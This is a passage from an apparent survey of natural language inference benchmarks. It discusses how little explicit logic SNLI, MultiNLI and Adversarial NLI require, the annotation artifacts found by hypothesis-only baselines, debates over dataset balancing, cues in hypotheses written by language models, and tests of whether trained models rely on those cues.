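Dropping a modifier usually makes a phrase more general, so the same rules apply. These rules explain why, in the FraCaS problems about delegates who finished something "on time", that phrase can be safely dropped after "some" but not after "no". A few modifiers, such as "former", are exceptions, since a former student is not a student. Two reversals of direction cancel out. "Nobody without a dog came" entails "Nobody without an animal came" because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction.

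An item that relies on such a reversal does test logic, because the answer depends on words like "no" and "every" whatever the sentence is about. Photo captions seldom provide such items. They mostly state that something is present or happening, and in such sentences replacing a word with a more general one is nearly always a valid inference. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection* (2017), ask what image the caption "all men are human" could possibly describe. A system that had learned only that "animals" can replace "dogs" would do well on captions without learning how "no" changes the inference.

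Natural logic can handle a large share of simple captions. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) describes LangPro, a theorem prover based on natural logic that reaches 84% accuracy on SICK, the set of simplified caption pairs. When LangPro proves an entailment or a contradiction, its answer matches the gold label 94% of the time. Some of the 84% comes from neutral pairs, which LangPro gets right just by finding no proof.

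### How often each kind occurs

Joshi and colleagues set out to find which kinds of inference MultiNLI contains. They sampled 10,071 pairs evenly across labels and genres, and trained two annotators to tag them with 15 categories in three groups:

- Linguistic: replacing, adding or removing a few words; rephrasing the syntax; and facts that the premise takes for granted.
- Logical: negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, conditionals, comparatives, relations between things, space, time, cause, and working out what a pronoun or description refers to.
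- Knowledge: facts about the world, and hierarchies such as "a piano is a musical instrument".

A category counted only if the reader needed it to reach the label, so a pair containing "not" was not automatically a negation item. The average pair had 1.6 categories. Changes of wording and syntax were common, while relations, space and hierarchies were rare. Only 19 pairs had the hierarchy tag, probably because the category for small changes of wording covered most replacements of "dogs" with "animals" and the like, which are common in SNLI. The researchers had also planned categories for counting and arithmetic, but dropped them after finding hardly any examples in SNLI or MultiNLI during a pilot study.

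The annotators reported that many neutral hypotheses added an intention or a detail that nobody could verify from the premise. In one pair, the premise describes a man named Nelson flattering Franklin Roosevelt, and the hypothesis adds that Nelson did it to gain political favor. To recognize the pair as neutral, a reader needs to notice little more than that the premise doesn't mention this motive.

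Agreement between the annotators was low, though Joshi and colleagues call it reasonable. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.226 on 600 pairs that both annotators tagged. On average, the two agreed on only about a quarter of the categories that either assigned to a pair. Agreement was especially poor on syntax, one of the two categories the study found most common. The study therefore gives only a rough estimate of how common each category is in MultiNLI.

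Adversarial NLI, a later dataset, ought to contain harder inferences. Its crowdworkers tried to write hypotheses that a trained model would label wrongly, in three rounds against different models. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and that other people had checked. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), tagged all 3,200 development pairs with a scheme of 40 inference types. A pair could have several tags, again only for what a person needed to reach the label. These are some of the types:

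| What the inference needs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Common facts about the world | 24.0% |
| Judging that something is likely | 24.0% |
| Working out that two expressions refer to the same thing | 21.6% |
| Comparing the meanings of words and phrases | 21.2% |
| Dates | 18.8% |
| Negation | 10.7% |
| "And", "or", "but" and similar words | 5.4% |
| Implications | 2.8% |
| Counting | 2.3% |

The largest group in the scheme, "Reasoning", contains 61.8% of pairs, but its name is misleading here. It consists of judgments of plausibility, common facts, and knowledge of what contains what, such as that Germany is in Europe. Explicit logical steps belong mostly under "implications", a type that includes cause and effect as well as modus ponens (inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A"). Only 2.8% of pairs, about 90, are of this type, so a model that got all of them wrong could still score 97%.

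Some of the other pairs are difficult for different reasons. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the gold label is entailment. The reader has to notice that two films share the title and know that the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019, since it was true only around then. The reader then has to subtract each film's release year from 2019 and combine the results.

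One linguist did all the tagging, which took several hundred hours. A second expert retagged 300 of the pairs, and the two agreed on the detailed tags 91% of the time. The paper compares this with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is much higher for rare tags. Two people who each gave a tag to a random 3% of pairs would agree about 94% of the time, mostly because both left it out. The figure for implications is therefore less certain than the 91% suggests. Still, the true figure would have to be several times higher for implications to be a main part of the dataset.

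### An attempt to measure dependence on logic

Li, Tian and colleagues (2022) reached a contrary conclusion in *To What Extent Do Natural Language Understanding Datasets Correlate to Logical Reasoning?* They tested whether a model does better on a dataset after being trained on logic puzzles, rather than tagging the dataset's items. The puzzles were synthetic sets of facts and rules, with a vocabulary of only 67 words. In one puzzle, Bob is quiet and blue. Quiet things are red, quiet red things are smart, and smart blue things are green, so Bob is green.

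For each dataset, they worked as follows:

1. They trained BERT further on the dataset's text without its labels, so that it would pick up the relevant knowledge.
2. They froze the network, trained a small classifier on top of it with the dataset's labels, and measured the accuracy, *R*₂.
3. They trained the network from step 1 on the logic puzzles, froze it, trained a new classifier on the dataset's labels, and measured the accuracy again, *R*₃.

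Their index of dependence on logic is the gain as a percentage of the final accuracy, 100 × (*R*₃ − *R*₂) / *R*₃. For the NLI datasets, they merged neutral and contradiction into one label and balanced the data, so guessing would get 50%. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 64.16% to 70.61%, an index of 9.13. SNLI's index was 10.31, while two general reading-comprehension datasets, BoolQ and DROP, had indices of 4.30 and 5.00. Li and colleagues concluded that NLI tasks often rely heavily on logical reasoning.

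ReClor consists of logical reasoning questions from admission tests, yet its index was only 2.27. Li and colleagues suggest that BERT lacked the background knowledge for ReClor, or that its logic is too entangled with other skills for the method to detect. They therefore describe the index as a lower bound. But if a dataset of logical reasoning questions can have a low index, the index cannot show that SNLI needs more logic than other datasets do.

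It is also unclear whether BERT learned logic from the puzzles. Solving each puzzle requires judging whether a statement is true given a text, so BERT may have only learned to compare a statement with a text, which helps on any NLI dataset. Training another network on a comparison task without logic would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study compares the puzzle-trained network only with one that had no such practice.

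The researchers also tested the reverse, whether NLI training helps a model solve rule puzzles. A frozen BERT without NLI training scored about 50% on the puzzles, which is chance. After training on SNLI or MultiNLI, it scored 60% or 61%, while a BERT trained fully on the puzzles reached almost 99%. NLI training therefore helped only a little with the puzzles.

### What the pairs leave out

Several ordinary patterns of argument are rare or missing in standard pairs:

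- Premises that work only together. Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl, so Ann is older than Carl.
- Chains of conditionals. If the pump fails, the tank overflows, and if the tank overflows, the alarm sounds. The pump has failed, so the alarm sounds.
- Reasoning by cases. The parcel went by road or by rail, and both routes pass through Lyon, so the parcel passed through Lyon.
- Elimination. The key is in the desk, the coat or the car. It is not in the desk or the coat, so it is in the car.

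Nearly half of the FraCaS problems have more than one premise. *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2019) reproduces one whose premises are that a Scandinavian won the Nobel Prize and that every Swede is Scandinavian. It does not follow that a Swede won, because the winner could be Norwegian. "Scandinavian" is more general than "Swede", just as "animals" is more general than "dogs", but here a premise states the relation. The reader has to combine the two premises and notice that the second supports only the inference from a Swede winning to a Scandinavian winning.

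Standard pairs often depend on an unstated second premise too. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis discuss an RTE pair in which Philip Morris makes Marlboro cigarettes and the hypothesis is that it owns the Marlboro brand. Three of four experts accepted the inference on the condition that making a product involves owning its brand. The fourth rejected it because a company can make a product without owning the brand. An item like this tests whether a system makes the same assumptions as the annotators, but it tests little of the system's ability to combine premises.

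Abzianidze analyses one exception, an RTE pair whose premise is about drugs that "slow down or halt" Alzheimer's disease and whose hypothesis is that drugs treat the disease. The proof starts from the assumption that the premise is true and the hypothesis false, then splits the single-sentence premise into two cases. A drug that slows the disease treats it, and so does a drug that halts it, so both cases contradict the assumption and the entailment holds. A human reader may well skip this reasoning by cases, though, because a sentence about drugs that work against a disease already suggests treatment.

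The way workers wrote the large datasets helps explain the gap. A worker who sees one caption and has to write three quick sentences has no reason to construct an argument. Items with several premises are also harder to check with untrained annotators. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues gave 15 FraCaS problems to 46 people, most of them university employees. The participants largely agreed with the official "yes" and "no" answers, but some chose "don't know" where FraCaS has a definite answer. The researchers suspect that people gave up on one such problem because keeping track of its premises was too much work.

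Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis argue from gaps like these that systems trained on SNLI and MultiNLI learn a much narrower kind of inference than people use. They regard human reasoning as a set of tools for different jobs. In a legal document, "Three representatives are needed" leaves room for a fourth, while in casual conversation it usually means exactly three. The researchers classify inferences by five contrasts:

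- about a particular situation, or general;
- precise or loose;
- from any genre, or from a specific one;
- dependent on outside knowledge, or self-contained;
- in dialogue or not.

By their account, neural systems at the time could draw loose inferences about particular situations, but not precise or general ones. No dataset tested dialogue, where speakers interrupt and correct each other and may disagree about the facts.

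The notion of contradiction that a system learns from SNLI can be loose. In one pair, the premise describes a man selling donuts at a world exhibition, the hypothesis describes a woman drinking coffee in a small café, and the gold label is contradiction. The label depends on SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same event, and on treating the man and the woman as one person. A system that made the same assumptions about legal documents would label many compatible statements as contradictions.

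Their main evidence comes from earlier experiments by Aarne Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who trained models on one dataset and tested them on another. On MultiNLI items, a recurrent network (a type of model common before BERT) scored 73.1% when trained on MultiNLI but 55.7% when trained on SNLI. On SNLI items, it scored 86.1% when trained on SNLI but 63.8% when trained on MultiNLI. Since both datasets use the same loose definition of inference, a difference in definition cannot explain the lower scores.

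The results show that much of what the network learned was specific to one dataset, but that part may not have been a type of reasoning, because the datasets also differ in vocabulary and style. The argument is strongest as a claim about what models learn from these datasets and are tested on. A model could learn other kinds of inference from other material, and its SNLI score would barely reflect them.

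### Difficult logic in short sentences

A sentence pair can still be hard. In Abzianidze's seven-word example, "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". Hovering is a way of flying, so the premise leads to the intermediate conclusion that many birds fly, which rules out the hypothesis.

For *LoNLI*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) built a large test from such short items. They wrote 363 templates covering 17 kinds of inference, mostly those of TaxiNLI, and made 1,000 pairs from each template by varying the names and other words. One premise gives the distances from Manchester to two other places, and the hypothesis states which is nearer. Another premise states that Sue is a dentist but Harry is not, which contradicts the hypothesis "Harry is a dentist". Some premises have two short sentences that the reader must combine. For example, the text compares Peter and George only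 with Diane, and the reader must work out how they compare with each other.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 90.2% on MultiNLI's own test and 68.2% on LoNLI. It did well on vocabulary and syntax and worse on comparisons, quantities, space and time. All the models tested failed on the pair about Harry. They also failed when a premise compared two people with a third but gave no way to compare them with each other. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. One template labels "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael" as entailing that Evelyn is stronger than Michael, although the two could be equally strong.

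Negation can make even a short premise difficult. Earlier tests mostly added "not" to the main verb of a MultiNLI sentence, which reverses the whole statement. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences in which the negation usually covers only part of the statement. "Not only Ed approved of the plan" implies that Ed approved, while "Not even Ed approved of the plan" implies that he did not. The researchers took their premises from a chapter on negation by the grammarians Geoffrey Pullum and Rodney Huddleston, and changed as few words as possible to make 258 pairs.

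RoBERTa, again fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.862 on MultiNLI pairs that contain negation, 0.676 on pairs with an added "not", and 0.580 on the new pairs. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Further training on pairs with an added "not" raised the F1 score on the new pairs to 0.629, but the score was only 0.486 on those that also involve quantities. For example, the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" entails that more than two people made the mistake and contradicts the claim that more than three did. The model answered "entailment" for both hypotheses.

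RoBERTa is far weaker than current models, so these scores don't reflect what AI can do now. But they show that a model could score about 90% on MultiNLI while failing many short items that depend on logical words, so MultiNLI contains too few such items to affect the score much.

Longer premises alone would not fix this. Premises average 14 words in SNLI, about 20 in MultiNLI and about 56 in Adversarial NLI, yet Adversarial NLI still has few explicit implications. Even a short premise may need careful logic, while only one sentence of a long premise may be relevant. The mix of items in SNLI and MultiNLI weakens them as tests of reasoning more than the length of their sentences does. Most items depend on wording, plausibility or added detail, and almost none contain an argument in which one conclusion leads to the next.

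## Lexical cues that give the label away

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences. "The man is asleep" contradicts a caption about a man juggling and follows from a caption about a man napping on a bench, so nobody should be able to label it without seeing the caption. Researchers check whether a dataset works this way with a hypothesis-only baseline. They train a classifier on the hypotheses and their gold labels, without the premises, and test it on new hypotheses alone. If the labels depend on both sentences, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

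Gururangan and colleagues ran this check with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If each hypothesis gave its label away either completely or not at all, a score of 67% would mean that about half of SNLI's hypotheses did so, and 53.9% would mean that a little under 30% of MultiNLI's did. Real cues only make a label more or less likely, so these estimates just give an idea of the scale.

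Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they already had in mind, and some phrasings became associated with particular labels. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. The premises can't reveal the labels in the same way, because each premise was paired with one hypothesis for every label.

### Ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The scores below are for test pairs, except MultiNLI's, which are for matched development pairs.

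| Dataset | Where the pairs came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | People judged ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People judged ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
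| ADD-1 | People judged ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People judged ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | People judged ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Relative to that baseline, its gains were by far the largest on the two datasets for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Its score was about double the baseline on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MultiNLI. The gains on the other datasets had other causes. In some FN+ sentences, a program had replaced one word with a supposed paraphrase, sometimes producing nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar suggested "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20%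 of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

The hypotheses in SPR describe participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these without a premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. The network, which read only the hypothesis, scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model that read both sentences was 80.6%. The items weren't written carelessly, and judging them takes real knowledge, but they don't test inference from a premise.

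On the four datasets with a tie, the network gave the most common label every time, so their hypotheses may still contain cues. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on SICK. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random item with a given label above a random item without it. Chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 on SNLI and 0.63 on SICK, so some of the habits of SNLI's writers also predict labels in a dataset built by a different method.

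### How the writing task produced the cues

A worker who has to write three sentences about each of many captions will save time by reusing a few methods, which differ from label to label.

The safest way to write a hypothesis that is definitely true is to say less than the caption does. Gururangan and colleagues found that SNLI's entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the caption probably had "dog", "guitar" or "beach". They also tend to use "some" or "at least" instead of exact numbers, and "person" instead of "man" or "woman".

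When asked for a sentence that might be true, workers added a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Neutral hypotheses therefore tend to contain adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite"), and reasons or purposes, often introduced by "because".

Cues for contradiction include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also include "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity a photograph might show, and "naked", which rules out any description of clothes. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

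Phrases can predict the label even better than single words. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) searched the training data for combinations of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses with "in this picture" are entailments, and 85.2% of those with "video games" are contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, while "going to" and "is winning" are associated with the neutral label.

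Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), since adding a detail takes more words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailments just by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect that overlap, but a model given both sentences can use it without processing their meaning.

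SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits. In the example about two dogs in a field, the sample entailment uses "animals" and "outdoors", the neutral answer states a purpose, and the contradiction mentions a couch. Each of these details became a cue for its label.

Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. The match is suggestive, but nobody collected a second version of SNLI with a different example. Photographs of dogs and beaches would also have led to some uses of "animals" and "outdoors" anyway.

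### Measuring a cue

To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

In an invented dataset with 10,000 hypotheses for each label, a certain word occurs in 300 contradictions, 30 entailments and 30 neutral hypotheses.

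- The share of all hypotheses that contain the word and are contradictions is 300 / 30,000 = 0.01.
- The share that contain the word is 360 / 30,000 = 0.012.
- The share that are contradictions is 1/3.
- The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.01 / (0.012 × 1/3) = 2.5.

So the word occurs in contradictions 2.5 times as often as it would if it were unrelated to the label. A classifier that labels every example containing the word a contradiction is right in 300 of 360 cases, or 83%.

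Even so, this word would hardly affect the classifier's overall score, because only 1.2% of the hypotheses contain it. Classifying those correctly 83% of the time instead of 33% adds only 0.6 percentage points, so a hypothesis-only score of 67% must come from a large number of cues. Real counts look similar. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that "no" appeared 461 times in a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs, 407 of them in contradictions. The word is a strong cue for contradiction, but most contradictions don't contain it.

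PMI alone overrates rare words. With three equally common labels, the ratio can't exceed 3, and a word that occurs once in the whole dataset reaches that maximum. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. A word seen once then gets a ratio of about 1.01, while the invented word still gets about 1.8.

### Deleting the easy items

Deleting the items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right can introduce new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. If every contradiction that contains "no" is deleted, the word remains only in entailment and neutral pairs, so it becomes a cue that the answer is not "contradiction". In the invented dataset, deleting the 300 contradictions would leave 60 hypotheses with the word, half of them entailments and half neutral. Guessing between those two labels would be right 50% of the time, which is still better than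 chance.

Deletion also removes good items. A dog is an animal, and a model that never sees pairs relying on that fact has less chance to learn it. Deletion can also remove most of the data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues deleted every SNLI training pair with at least one phrase that goes with a single label more than half the time, which left only 4% of the pairs. A network trained on these scored 66.9% on the ordinary test set, compared with 76.4% for the same network trained on a random sample of equal size. The cues still help on the ordinary test set, so the lower score doesn't show that the network had become worse at inference.

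Zhang and colleagues weighted pairs differently in training instead of deleting them. Each pair's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone. If the invented word were the only clue to the label, each of its 300 contradictions would have a weight of 1.2, and each of the 60 other pairs a weight of 12. The total weight for each label would then be 360, so the word would no longer predict the label.

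The probabilities are estimates, and a small error in a low one changes the weight a lot, so the researchers had to limit the weights. With a suitable limit, the AUC of a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI fell from 0.85 to 0.53. Weighting helps with training, but a test set still needs balanced items if people are to take its accuracy at face value.

### Should any word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position on balance. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. A word's effect depends on its context. For example, the hypothesis "The dog is not asleep" contradicts the premise "The dog is asleep" but follows from "The dog is chasing a ball." Understanding language requires combining words, so a test that rewards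 a system for spotting one of them partly measures something other than understanding.

They also model how biased writing creates cues. Suppose a word would naturally appear equally often with each of two labels. Whenever a writer thinks of an example with the word and the second label, the writer discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every example with the first label, only 1 − *r* examples with the second survive, so the first label's share of examples containing the word becomes 1 / (2 − *r*). That share is 50% with no bias, 67% if the writer discards half of the examples with the second label, and 100% if the writer discards them all. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same writers does not reduce the bias, but does make it easier to detect.

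To detect it, Gardner and colleagues test whether a word's share of one label differs from one third by more than chance would explain:

*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs and *p* is the share of those occurrences that have the label. The invented word has a *z* of about 20. A word that occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them with one label, has a *z* of 8, although PMI would rank it near the bottom. Both words count as cues because they exceed a threshold of about 5, which is strict enough for SNLI's 28,000 different words. The test flags many more words than PMI does, including "to" and "for" as cues for neutral and "there" for entailment.

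Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this standard is impossible to meet. In their toy example of classifying opinions, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced, yet a system could memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" does. If the pairs were balanced too, longer phrases could still predict the label, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some correlations are worth learning, since people rely on default assumptions whenever a text leaves something out.

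Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these correlations differ in kind. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a good review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the opinion, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so a system that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on other reviews. Counting words can't distinguish the two cases, because that requires knowing what the words mean and which ones should affect the label.

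General words in entailments are a mixed case on Eisenstein's account. A vague statement is true in more situations than a specific one, so "There are people outdoors" would be a good guess even if nobody had primed the workers. The objections are strongest for training data, where a default assumption may be useful. For a test of reasoning, Gardner and colleagues have the better argument, because a correct answer that a system can reach without reading the premise is not evidence of inference, whether the cue comes from a worker's habit or from a fact about the world.

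### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Language models can now write such sentences far more cheaply than people can. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether models also leave fewer cues. They gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and a third of its training captions. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's sentences and on the human sentences for the same captions, and checked the labels of 300 pairs from each set by hand.

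| Writer | Hypothesis-only BERT | Hypothesis-only word counts | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's examples had the most accurate labels but also the strongest cues. Checking whether each label is correct doesn't reveal cues, because every label can be correct even when some phrases appear mostly under one label. For example, "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about two women hiking, but "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. The models probably repeat phrases because they answer each request without access to their other answers.

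Like the workers, the models used "person" and "outdoors" for entailments, added intentions and friendships for neutral hypotheses, and used "sleeping" or "no" for contradictions. A BERT classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other human-written ones, so GPT-4 seems to have followed the same habits more consistently than people do.

The models also copied wording from their instructions. The sample entailment starts with "There", and the word is so common in Mistral's entailments that it predicts the label 99% of the time. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), the extended version of the study, reports that a classifier restricted to ten words scores above 60% on each model's sentences but barely beats always guessing the most common label on SNLI.

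These were the raw outputs of models from 2023, all produced with one prompt. Varied prompts or a filter for repeated phrases might have given much better results.

### Newer ways of collecting pairs

Changing what annotators start from when they write hypotheses can remove many cues. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had professional annotators write 8,500 training pairs under each of several procedures. When annotators wrote in empty text boxes, as is usual, a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 57.9%. Using whole paragraphs as premises lowered this to 48.3%. When annotators instead edited a copy of the premise, the score was 40.4%, and the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. RoBERTa still scored 82.9% on the edited pairs when given both sentences, compared with 84.8% for the usual method, so noisier labels can't explain most of the drop in the hypothesis-only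 score.

The researchers still called their main result negative because they had hoped for better training data. RoBERTa models first trained on the edited pairs averaged 69.6 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight other language tasks, compared with 72.2 for models first trained on the usual kind. The researchers suggest that the new procedures may be more useful for building tests, which is the use that matters for judging reasoning.

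*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write new pairs modelled on difficult MultiNLI items. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs and could make small corrections. A hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Some cues remained, including "no" and "not", and there were new ones with no obvious explanation, such as "second" and "was". Because GPT-3 had also written the premises, they too contained cues to the label, and a premise-only classifier scored 42.9%. In early trials, workers with more freedom to rewrite the sentences had reintroduced the familiar cues.

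A low hypothesis-only score can also reflect too little training data. On Adversarial NLI, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues' hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 34.3%, about chance, after training on 8,500 pairs. After training on the full collection of 1.1 million pairs, which includes SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 53.2%. RoBERTa had not learned the task from the small sample, since it scored only 35.7% even when given the premises. The 40.4% for edited pairs might also rise with more training data.

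*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two large language models. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because these scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would get an F1 of only about 17%, averaged over three equally common labels, even if the hypotheses contained many cues. A low score is evidence of robustness only if the classifier has trained on many of the dataset's own hypotheses, since that is how it would learn the cues.

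## Whether trained models rely on the cues

A hypothesis-only classifier that scores 67% on SNLI proves that the hypotheses contain cues. But it is a separate model that never had a premise to use. A model trained on both sentences might learn the same cues, learn to compare the sentences, or do some of each. Three different claims are therefore at stake:

- The dataset contains cues that predict the labels.
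- A model trained on whole pairs uses those cues.
- The model uses nothing else.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, takes an above-chance score on partial input as a sign that models learn to exploit the cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) holds that such a score shows only that a cue exists. The second reading is safer, because a classifier trained without premises can learn only from cues.

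Testing an ordinary model with the premises removed doesn't show whether it relies on the cues either. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, the model has never seen a pair with a missing premise, so its answer may only reflect the strange input. Researchers have instead looked for pairs where the cue suggests one label but a different label is correct. The experiments described here date from 2018 to 2023 and used models trained or fine-tuned on NLI datasets. These models were all much weaker than current systems.

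### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split each test set in two. They called an item "easy" if the classifier labelled it correctly and "hard" if it did not. They then tested three strong models of the time, which had trained on whole pairs:

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
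| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the matched test set.)

The scores on hard items show that these models used more than the cues. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong, so a model that followed the same cues and ignored the premise would score 0% on them. DIIN scored 72.7% on SNLI's hard items. Stronger hypothesis-only classifiers find some cues that this one missed, but they reach only about 70% on all of SNLI, so the extra cues can't explain much of DIIN's success.

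Gururangan and colleagues concluded instead that the models rely heavily on artifacts and that most of their success comes from the easy items. But easy items make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so nearly any model would get most of its correct answers on them. About 72% of DIIN's correct answers were on easy items, only slightly more than those items' share of the test.

The drop of about 21 points is better evidence that DIIN used the cues, since cues would help on easy items and mislead on hard ones. However, hard items may also be harder for other reasons, which the split can't separate from the effect of cues. For example, "animal" is a cue, but inferring "animal" from "dog" is also simple, so an item like this may be easy even without the cue. Hard items also probably include more mislabeled examples, because a classifier that predicts the usual label for a hypothesis will tend to disagree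 with a mistaken label.

### Cues that a hypothesis-only baseline cannot find

The hard items may still contain cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appears equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

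A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so they also built a version that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only classifier can solve. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. When the premise has word A, word B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction, and D means neutral. A different code word in the premise changes which labels B, D and F stand for. Either code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely, but the two together determine the label.

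To look for such patterns in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for the hypothesis alone, a difference equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors. In one item that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". Given the noun, the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". Several training captions describe children smiling at a camera and are paired with hypotheses about crying children, and BERT represented the new item as similar to those.

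The word "camera" is a reasonable hint that somebody is smiling, but it doesn't establish that the boy isn't crying. A low hypothesis-only score therefore rules out shortcuts that use the hypothesis alone, but not those that depend on both sentences.

### HANS and the overlap heuristics

The most obvious shortcut of that kind is to guess "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned this guess, using a dataset they called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three heuristics:

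| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | A pair on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
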